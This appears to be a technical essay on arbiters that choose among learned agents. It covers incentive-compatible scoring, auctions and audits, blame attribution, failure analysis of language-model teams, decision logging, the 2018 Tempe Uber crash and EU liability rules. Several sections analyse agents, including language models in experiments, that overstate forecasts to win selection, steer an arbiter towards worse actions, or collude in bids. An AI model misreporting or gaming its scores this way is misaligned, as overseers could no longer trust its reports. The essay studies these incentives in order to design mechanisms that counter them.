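With a penalty weight of 1, a selection benefit of 0.01 rewards overstatements of up to 0.1. Zhou and colleagues point out that no finite weight removes this incentive, because an agent gets the full benefit of selection as soon as it crosses the cut-off, while the penalty for crossing shrinks towards zero the closer the agent is to the cut-off. When they added a Brier score to the payoff, their language models overstated by only 0.070, but 51.6 percent of eligible agents still crossed the cut-off.

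An unselected proposal also can't be scored on its outcome, because if the robot follows one policy, nobody finds out whether the other's crossing would have succeeded. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that simply applying a proper scoring rule does not produce truthful reports in this situation.

Scoring a forecaster only on the chosen action can even reward it for steering the arbiter to a bad one. In an example from *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Honest forecasts lead to an action with two equally likely outcomes, for an expected score of $\ln 0.5$, or about −0.69. Suppose the alternative action fails nine times in ten. If the forecaster says the better action is sure to fail, the arbiter takes the worse one, and the forecaster's expected score rises to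 about −0.33 because failure is easy to predict. The false forecast doesn't lower its score, since nobody tries the action it describes. The paper's remedy is to score several forecasters against one another, so that one can gain only if others lose. Choosing a more predictable action then gives no advantage if it raises all their scores equally.

Random audits are another remedy, if someone can check a proposal without carrying it out. In Zhou and colleagues' design, the system checks each proposal with a fixed probability, whether or not the arbiter selected it, and divides the resulting score by that probability. This keeps the expected score the same but makes individual scores vary more. At an audit rate of 10 percent, the variance was 15 to 30 times as high as with full auditing, and in more than half of the rounds the system checked none of the six proposals.

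The design also changes how much an agent gains from being selected. It subtracts the benefit of selection from the agent's payoff, as Craig Boutilier proposed in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011). It then pays a selected agent according to the audited outcome and charges it for the value that the other agents could have provided without it. Suppose only one agent can be selected, an agent estimates its chance of being right at 0.5, and its rival reports 0.7. If the agent claims 0.8, it wins, expects to earn 0.5 and pays 0.7, for an expected loss of 0.2. With a weight of 1 on the Brier score, overstating its chance lowers its expected payoff by another 0.09.

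Zhou and colleagues tested these payoffs with a tool that showed each language model the expected payoff of every permitted report. With only the Brier score added, 75.3 percent of eligible agents crossed the cut-off. This fell to 2.1 percent with Boutilier's compensation and 0.8 percent with the full design. However, the compensation alone produced the same selection as honest reports would have in 92.5 percent of queries, compared with 85.5 percent for the full design.

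The guarantee assumes that agents don't collude, that they consider only the current round, and that they can't change their proposals to gain selection. It also requires engineers to know exactly what selection is worth to each agent. In simulations where the assumed benefit was off by 5 percent, the full design produced the honest selection only 46.5 percent of the time, and compensation alone did so about 15 percent of the time. Audits are also harder for robots than for web searches, since the robot would have to simulate the rejected crossing or make it.

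### Auctions for the right to act

When there is only one place to fill, that design charges the winner the highest rival report, as in a *second-price auction*, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it can't do better than bidding what winning is worth to it. If the weaker warehouse policy bids 9 for a crossing worth 6 and the better one bids 8, the weaker policy wins and pays 8, for a loss of 2. Bidding less than 6 could only make it lose auctions it would have profited from.

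Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, hold such an auction at every step. The winner acts, collects the reward, and then sells the resulting state to the winner of the next auction. If $b_k(s')$ is agent $k$'s bid in that next state, the profit of winning agent $i$ is

$$r + \gamma \max_k b_k(s') - \max_{j \neq i} b_j(s)$$

An agent that carries a bin halfway can therefore earn something even if another agent delivers it.

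Chang and colleagues prove that it is a *Nash equilibrium* for every agent to bid its true Q-value, which is the value of letting it act now and choosing the best agents afterwards. This means that no agent can gain by changing only its own bids. If each agent's valuation of a turn were always this Q-value, bidding it would be the agent's best strategy whatever the others did, and the best agent would always win. The proven result is weaker because, in practice, the valuations depend on later bids.

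The previous winner receives the highest bid, but the new winner pays only the second-highest. The new winner can therefore bid far too much without paying more, which makes the previous winner's action look more valuable than it was. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. To prevent this, they add a clone of every agent so that the two highest bids are equal at the equilibrium.

Other equilibria can give the turn to an agent that values it less. If a turn is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, it is also an equilibrium for the first to bid 100 and the second to bid 0. The first wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to displace it. Clones add competition but don't rule this out, because it is still an equilibrium for one agent to bid 100 and all the others, clones included, to bid 0.

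In the simplest experiment, four actions gave rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The auction with clones produced bids closer to these values than the same auction without clones, or one in which winners paid their own bids. In the next task, a corridor with a reward only at the far end, auctions without clones failed to learn the best policy. Even with clones, when sellers could receive more than buyers paid, the agent that moved away from the goal outbid the one that moved towards it. The auction learned fastest when it had clones and the second-highest bid set both what the buyer paid and what the seller received.

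The result assumes that each agent maximizes its own profit without colluding, and the experiments used small simulated tasks. Even truthful bids reflect only expected reward. If the reward penalizes collisions too lightly, the bids will underweight them too, so the arbiter still needs a separate safety check.

### Making influence depend on accuracy

An arbiter can also reward accurate forecasts with a higher chance of future selection. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, study forecasters who predict a series of yes-or-no events and report whatever gives them the best chance of selection in the next round. In each round they all predict the same event, so the outcome can be used to score every forecast, including those that weren't selected. An arbiter can score all its agents this way only if they forecast something that its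 choice doesn't affect, such as whether a lorry will arrive in the next hour.

A standard method called multiplicative weights, a close relative of Hedge, reduces each forecaster's weight according to its error and then divides by the total. Freeman and colleagues show that this division can reward misreporting even when the error measure is a proper scoring rule. Suppose three forecasters start with equal weights. One believes an event has a probability of 0.5, and the other two report 0. If the event happens, the other two lose weight, so each unit of the first forecaster's weight becomes a larger share of the total. The first forecaster therefore gains by reporting slightly more than 0.5. In this example, with a learning rate of 0.5, reporting 0.53 raises its expected chance of selection only from 38.55 to 38.57 percent.

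Their alternative updates the selection probabilities directly. If $p_i$ is forecaster $i$'s probability and $\ell_i$ is its loss, the new probability is

$$p_i \Big(1 - \eta\big(\ell_i - \textstyle\sum_j p_j \ell_j\big)\Big)$$

The new probabilities already add up to one, so no division is needed. Each forecaster's probability falls in proportion to its own loss, so a forecaster maximizes its expected probability by reporting its real belief, which minimizes its expected loss. With $K$ forecasters and $T$ events, regret is at most $2\sqrt{T \ln K}$, the same growth rate as for standard methods.

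Freeman and colleagues tested the new rule on public forecasts of American football games, with 267 games per season. It performed almost identically to multiplicative weights but worse than Hedge. Because people had already made these forecasts, the test measures how much accuracy the rule loses, but not whether it makes people more honest.

The guarantee covers only forecasters who look one round ahead. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first method that makes honesty strictly best for forecasters who look further ahead and still has an average regret that tends to zero. The method assumes that each forecaster believes the rounds are independent. A robot's agents would rarely satisfy this assumption, because each action changes the state for the next decision.

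### When agents collude

The guarantees for scoring rules, auctions and selection weights all cover only the case where one agent changes its reports while the others keep theirs fixed. Agents that coordinate can undermine these guarantees. Suppose two copies of a policy each value a turn at 8 and a third agent values it at 5. If one copy bids 0, the other still wins but pays 5 instead of 8.

The robot takes the same action as before, but in the version of the auction in which learning was fastest, the previous agent also receives only 5. That agent therefore learns to undervalue reaching this state and may start to avoid a good route. The clones meant to prevent bubbles are copies of this kind, so engineers have to train each one on its own profit, not on the pair's combined profit.

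### Agents that never get a turn

An agent that rarely wins selection gathers little experience of its own and may never improve. This problem, called *starvation*, can occur even when the arbiter's scores are accurate. Suppose a new policy is worth 5 now but would be worth 9 after 100 practice crossings, and an older policy is worth 7. An arbiter that always picks the policy with the higher current value will never pick the new one, so it stays at 5. A good agent can also starve after a few unlucky attempts, as experts do in a gate collapse.

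Language-model routers can also settle on one candidate. *RouterWorld* (2026) reports that some routers in a benchmark on agent tasks always selected a single model. One of them, Graph-Router, was 67.95 percent accurate, the same as always choosing Qwen, while another router reached about 78 percent. The benchmark used previously collected answers, so it shows that a router can neglect useful candidates but not how neglect affects an agent's learning.

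*Forced exploration* gives every agent some turns regardless of its score. When Freeman and colleagues' arbiter receives only the selected forecast, it mixes its selection probabilities with a uniform distribution of weight $\gamma$, so each of $K$ forecasters is selected with probability at least $\gamma/K$. For 5 forecasters and 10,000 rounds, their formula gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.059, so each forecaster gets at least 117 turns on average. Chang and colleagues get a similar effect in their four-action experiment by randomly excluding bidders from each auction, so every agent sometimes wins.

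For a robot, these turns can be dangerous. If an untrained policy hits something once in 20 crossings and gets 2 percent of the turns, it causes one collision per 1,000 crossings overall, twice the rate of the warehouse baseline in the first example. Those 100 practice crossings would cause five collisions on average. A safety filter can block the dangerous proposals, but the agent may then not learn to avoid them, as in the Snake experiment. The agent could instead practice in an accurate simulation, as with fading out a shield.

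The agent can instead learn from other agents' actions. The system records each state, executed action, reward and next state, and every agent can train on this shared record with an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning. Sharing the record adds no dangerous crossings, and an agent that almost never wins selection still gets as much data as the winner.

But the record contains only actions that some agent took. If the winning policy always slows down near people, the other agents get no evidence about swerving, and their value estimates for it may be far too high. An arbiter that relies on those estimates could then choose a swerve that no agent has tried. Forced exploration would reveal the bad estimate, but the robot would have to swerve to do it. Shared data can also give all the agents the same gaps, which makes common-cause failures more likely.

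## Who is answerable for the chosen action

Suppose two learned agents both overrate a swerve that neither has tried, the arbiter chooses it, and the robot hits someone. An engineer will want to know what caused the accident and which component to fix. The injured person may also want to know who is to blame, meaning who knew or should have known of the danger and could have acted differently. A court decides whether anyone must pay or face punishment, and the law sometimes makes a company pay when nobody was to blame. An arbiter can cause an accident, but only the people and companies that built it, set it up or ran it can be blamed or held liable.

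### Dividing up the causes

Suppose each of two agents proposes a harmful action, and the arbiter would accept either one over a safe baseline action. Lawyers often start with the *but-for test*, which asks whether the harm would have happened without a particular party's fault. If either agent had proposed something safe, the arbiter would have taken the other's harmful action. Under this test, then, neither agent counts as a cause of the harm. Only the arbiter does, because it could have prevented the harm by choosing the baseline.

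The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the blame among the three components. If the components were corrected one at a time in random order, each one's share would be the probability that its correction is the one that finally prevents the harm.

| Order of correction | Correction that prevents the harm |
|---|---|
| Agent 1, agent 2, arbiter | Agent 2 |
| Agent 2, agent 1, arbiter | Agent 1 |
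| Any of the four other orders | Arbiter |

The arbiter's share is 4/6, or 2/3, and each agent's is 1/6. These shares reasonably describe how much each component mattered, but they are a poor measure of fault. With $n$ harmful agents instead of two, the arbiter's share is $n/(n+1)$. With nine agents, it is 90 percent and each agent's share is about 1 percent, although the arbiter and the first two agents are as bad as before.

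The shares of responsibility also depend on whether a baseline was available. Without one, a sound arbiter can prevent the harm only if at least one agent proposes a safe action. Correcting any two of the three components, the arbiter and the two agents, would then prevent the harm, but correcting only one would not. Each component therefore gets a third, although none is responsible under the but-for test.

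Neither calculation accounts for what anyone knew. If one agent's supplier hid a failed safety test and the other's warned the buyer to use a collision check, each agent still gets a sixth, although most people would blame the first supplier far more.

### Properties that cannot all hold

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, extend such divisions to agents that act over many steps. They measure what went wrong by the inefficiency

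$$\Delta = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^b)$$

which is the expected discounted reward of the best joint policy minus that of the agents' actual one. For each group $S$ of agents, $\Delta_S$ is the reward the group could recover by changing its own policies while the others kept theirs. A blame method turns these numbers into a score for each agent. Four of the properties one might want are:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the whole inefficiency.
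- **Symmetry:** two agents that make the same difference to every group get the same score.
- **Invariance:** an agent that makes no difference to any group gets zero.
- **Performance monotonicity:** an agent doesn't get more blame for switching to a policy that does at least as well, given what the others do.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method has all four. A small invented example shows why. One agent drives the robot fast or slowly, and an overseer either lets it drive or stops it.

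| Reward | Overseer lets it drive | Overseer stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent drives slowly | 10 | 2 |
| Agent drives fast | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the agent always drives fast. If the overseer lets it drive, the agent could recover all 8 lost points by itself and the overseer could add nothing, so under invariance the overseer gets zero blame. If the overseer stops the robot, neither can improve the result alone, so under symmetry and efficiency each gets 4 points of blame. But the reward is 2 in both cases, so under performance monotonicity the overseer's blame must not rise from zero to 4.

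The Shapley value does not satisfy performance monotonicity, which is a problem for a system with overrides. If fast driving were worth 0 because of collisions, stopping the robot would raise the reward from 0 to 2, but the overseer's Shapley blame would still rise from 1 to 4. Triantafyllou and colleagues observed a similar effect in a simulated grid where one agent could override another by accepting a penalty. The overriding agent didn't get the least blame when it responded optimally to the other agent's true policy. A company that used such scores to train or select its overseers would reward the wrong behaviour.

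Other methods make a different trade-off. In another test world, four agents all choose the wrong action, and at least $m$ of them must switch for the group to succeed. The total share of the inefficiency that each method assigns follows from the definitions.

| Method | $m$ = 1 | $m$ = 2 | $m$ = 3 | $m$ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 400% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Banzhaf index | 50% | 150% | 150% | 50% |
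| Shapley value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average participation | 100% | 73% | 33% | 7% |

Marginal contribution is a numerical version of the but-for test, assigning each agent blame equal to the loss it could have recovered alone. Every agent therefore gets full blame if any one of them could have fixed the problem, but no one is blamed if the fix needed two. The Banzhaf index averages the difference an agent makes over all groups of the other agents, and the total blame it assigns can exceed the loss. Average participation, which Triantafyllou and colleagues propose, splits what each group could recover equally among the members who contribute to the recovery, then averages over groups. It never assigns more blame than there was loss, and it keeps a weaker form of performance monotonicity, but it accounts for little of the loss from a failure that took four agents.

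All these scores require knowing the agents' policies. Triantafyllou and colleagues add a condition named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under this condition, an agent never gets more blame just because its policy is uncertain. They satisfy it by giving each agent the lowest score consistent with the evidence. In their experiments, using an estimated policy usually over-blamed an agent, and more so as uncertainty grew. Assigning the lowest score never over-blamed an agent, but it left more of the loss unexplained.

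Inefficiency is an average over everything that might happen, but an accident investigation concerns one event. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) instead examines specific events in a single run, using causal models of how each decision led to the next. It also cites an earlier framework in which an agent's degree of blame depends on what the agent believed, which is closer to the ordinary idea of fault.

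### Finding the agent that made a language-model team fail

Teams of language-model agents leave a written record of nearly everything they do, which might make failures easier to attribute. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 annotated failures from 127 teams. One team, Magentic-One, was built by hand, and an algorithm assembled the rest.

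Three experts spent 84 hours assigning each failure to one agent and one *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Before discussing their labels, each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of them. If a record contains several decisive errors, the benchmark's rule is to assign the failure to the earliest. The benchmark also rests on the assumption that later steps go right once an error is corrected. In the example with two harmful proposals, the agent that spoke first would therefore get all the blame, although it gets none under the but-for test and a sixth under the Shapley value.

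Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the culprit. The model read the whole record at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over tests where the model was given the correct answer to the team's task and tests where it wasn't.

| Method | Right agent, algorithm-built teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, algorithm-built teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
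|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 52.7 | 54.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Repeated halving | 37.1 | 44.0 | 20.3 | 6.9 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |

Averaged over both kinds of team, the best accuracy was 53.5 percent for finding the agent and 14.2 percent for finding the step, compared with 11.6 percent for guessing the step at random. When GPT-4o didn't know the correct answer, all three methods did worse than chance at finding the step in the algorithm-built teams. In that same setting, the step-by-step method also did worse than chance at finding the agent, scoring 26.0 percent against 29.1 for guessing, although Zhang and colleagues write that every method beats chance at this task.

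Combining methods helped somewhat. When GPT-4o first read the whole record to pick an agent and then checked only that agent's steps, it found the right step in 12.3 percent of Magentic-One's failures, but used about 70 percent more text than the step-by-step method alone. On the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, all three basic methods had close to zero accuracy. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 weren't consistently better than GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well do better, though very high scores would be hard to interpret because the experts had doubts about their own labels.

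The methods were more accurate about totals than about single cases. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of Magentic-One's failures, which helps an engineer decide what to improve but doesn't help anyone who has to establish what caused a particular failure. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* found instead that the coordinating agent caused about two thirds of failures. The two results don't contradict each other, because the teams and the rules for assigning blame were different, but neither should be quoted as a general fact about such teams.

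### What a decision log needs to contain

Suppose the warehouse robot follows policy B across the aisle and hits someone. B's predicted collision risk was 0.004, below the arbiter's limit of 0.01. If the log stored only the chosen action and its score, an investigator could see that the arbiter kept to its limit, but not that it had rejected a baseline action with an eighth of the predicted risk.

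One can work out what else to record by listing the questions an investigator would ask.

| Question | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| Was a safer action available? | Every proposal, including the rejected baseline action |
| Why did this proposal win? | Every score and which component supplied it, the selection rule, and the thresholds and weights in force |
| Would the arbiter do the same again? | The version of each policy and of the arbiter, any random numbers used, which policy was in control, and any running timers |
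| What situation was the arbiter responding to? | The state as the arbiter saw it, with the time of each measurement |
| Did the robot carry out the choice? | The command sent and the movement measured afterwards |

With this record, an engineer can rerun the decision with one thing changed, such as the risk limit. At any limit from 0.0005 up to 0.004, the arbiter would have chosen the baseline. Investigators would then turn to whoever set the limit at 0.01, and the log should record who that was and when they set it.

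Most of this data takes little storage. At one kilobyte per decision and ten decisions a second, a robot that runs continuously produces about 160 gigabytes in six months. Adding a one-megabyte camera image to every decision raises that to about 160 terabytes. Engineers may therefore keep raw images only from around the time of incidents, but then they lose that evidence for any incident the system fails to detect.

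Even a complete log can't show how the rejected baseline action would have turned out, because the person might have moved differently in front of a slower robot. A simulation can estimate the outcome, but the estimate is only as reliable as its model of how people move. A single log also can't show whether the risk score was wrong. If the predicted risk was one collision in 250 crossings, one collision is little evidence that the prediction was wrong. Rerunning a neural network reproduces its proposal but doesn't explain it. Evidence of what the designers knew about the danger is more likely to be in their emails and test reports than in the robot's memory.

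### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV, was running Uber's experimental driving system, and Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

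| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes back and forth between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision and holds off emergency braking for one second |
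| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

Each new classification erased the object's history, so the system repeatedly treated a moving person as standing still. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Like a dwell time that also applies in emergencies, the delay used up the time in which braking could help. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² from the start of that second would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. This ignores the time brakes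 take to build up force.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems sent one. The car therefore had two controllers for its brakes and no arbiter, and the companies dealt with the conflict by switching off the simpler controller.

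Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. It had also designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when braking would have started. Uber and Volvo resolved the conflict after the crash by changing Uber's radar frequency and agreeing on which system's braking command takes priority in which circumstances.

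Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had put two employees in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it switched to one.

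The but-for test identifies too many causes here. An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. Volvo's braking would probably have prevented it. In Uber's simulation, the company's software from six months later also prevented it. If any one of these three corrections would have been enough on its own, the Shapley value assigns each a one-third share. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

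Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Polk (2019), a prosecutor from a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local office had worked with Uber before. She wrote in her letter that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable, but gave no reasons. She also wrote that the video of the collision probably didn't depict events accurately, and the NTSB found that people at the site could see much further at night than the recording suggests. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme.

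Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*, 2023). Her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame, partly because it had left her without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that watching the road was her only job.

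### A gap, or a person in the way

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. Their makers can't fully predict or control what the machines will do after learning, so blaming the makers is unjust, and nobody else has enough control to be blamed instead.

The Tempe crash is a weak example of such a gap. People decided to erase the tracking history, delay the braking, switch off Volvo's system and remove the second employee, and all of these decisions could have been reviewed beforehand. The case does show how responsibility can be diluted within a company, where a different person may make each decision and no single decision looks like a crime.

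Matthias's argument is stronger when an agent discovers a gap in its safety filter during training, because no engineer chose the resulting behaviour. Critics can reply that somebody chose to train the agent against an imperfect filter and deploy it among people, and that this is enough for blame. I don't think this fully answers him. Blaming someone for taking a known kind of risk is different from blaming them for the particular harm, and it becomes harder to justify as the behaviour gets stranger. Companies can still be liable for such harm, since liability doesn't always require blame.

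Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the *moral crumple zone* fits Tempe better. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and its maker. At Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop watching a machine that usually works. It found that Uber had not adequately guarded against this. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

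But Vasquez had more control than the idea requires. Her job was to watch the road whether or not an alert sounded. She had trained for three weeks, completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and worked under a policy on phone use. She was at fault, but her employer should have planned for this kind of fault. The objection is therefore that the outcome was disproportionate, because the only person criminally convicted was the one with the least influence over the design.

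A human fallback, like any other, works only if the arbiter hands over control in time. If it alerts the operator a fifth of a second before impact, the operator has no time to prevent the collision but may still be blamed for it.

### What European law requires

The EU's product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by a defect, even without proof of fault. The maker of a defective component can be liable too. When several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, so a court doesn't have to decide how much the arbiter and its agents each contributed before that person is paid. The companies can argue about their shares afterwards. If a company doesn't disclose evidence when a court orders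 it to, the court presumes that the product was defective until the company shows otherwise, which gives companies a reason to hand over their decision logs.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) imposes duties that apply before any accident. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Providers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The general logging rule is meant to provide traceability but doesn't list rejected proposals, scores or thresholds, so a provider could arguably comply with a log that leaves out the baseline action.

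Under Article 25, a supplier of a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs, though many free and open-source components are exempt. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns another system into a high-risk one, takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then help by supplying information, unless it had expressly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one, an exception the law firm Steptoe also describes. When an arbiter combines policies from several companies, these rules determine what each company must be able to explain.

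None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. A type of system already on the market by the relevant date can still be sold without the new duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The amendment's explanatory text leaves unclear whether replacing one learned policy behind an unchanged arbiter counts as a significant change.

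The warehouse robot is treated differently because the July amendment moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The list of provisions to carry over includes the logging articles but not Article 25, so the supply-chain duties may not apply to machinery.

UN Regulation 157, which sets approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems in cars, requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, when it signals the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. These records would show whether the person or the system was driving at a given moment. The regulation doesn't require the recorder to store manoeuvres the system evaluated and rejected.
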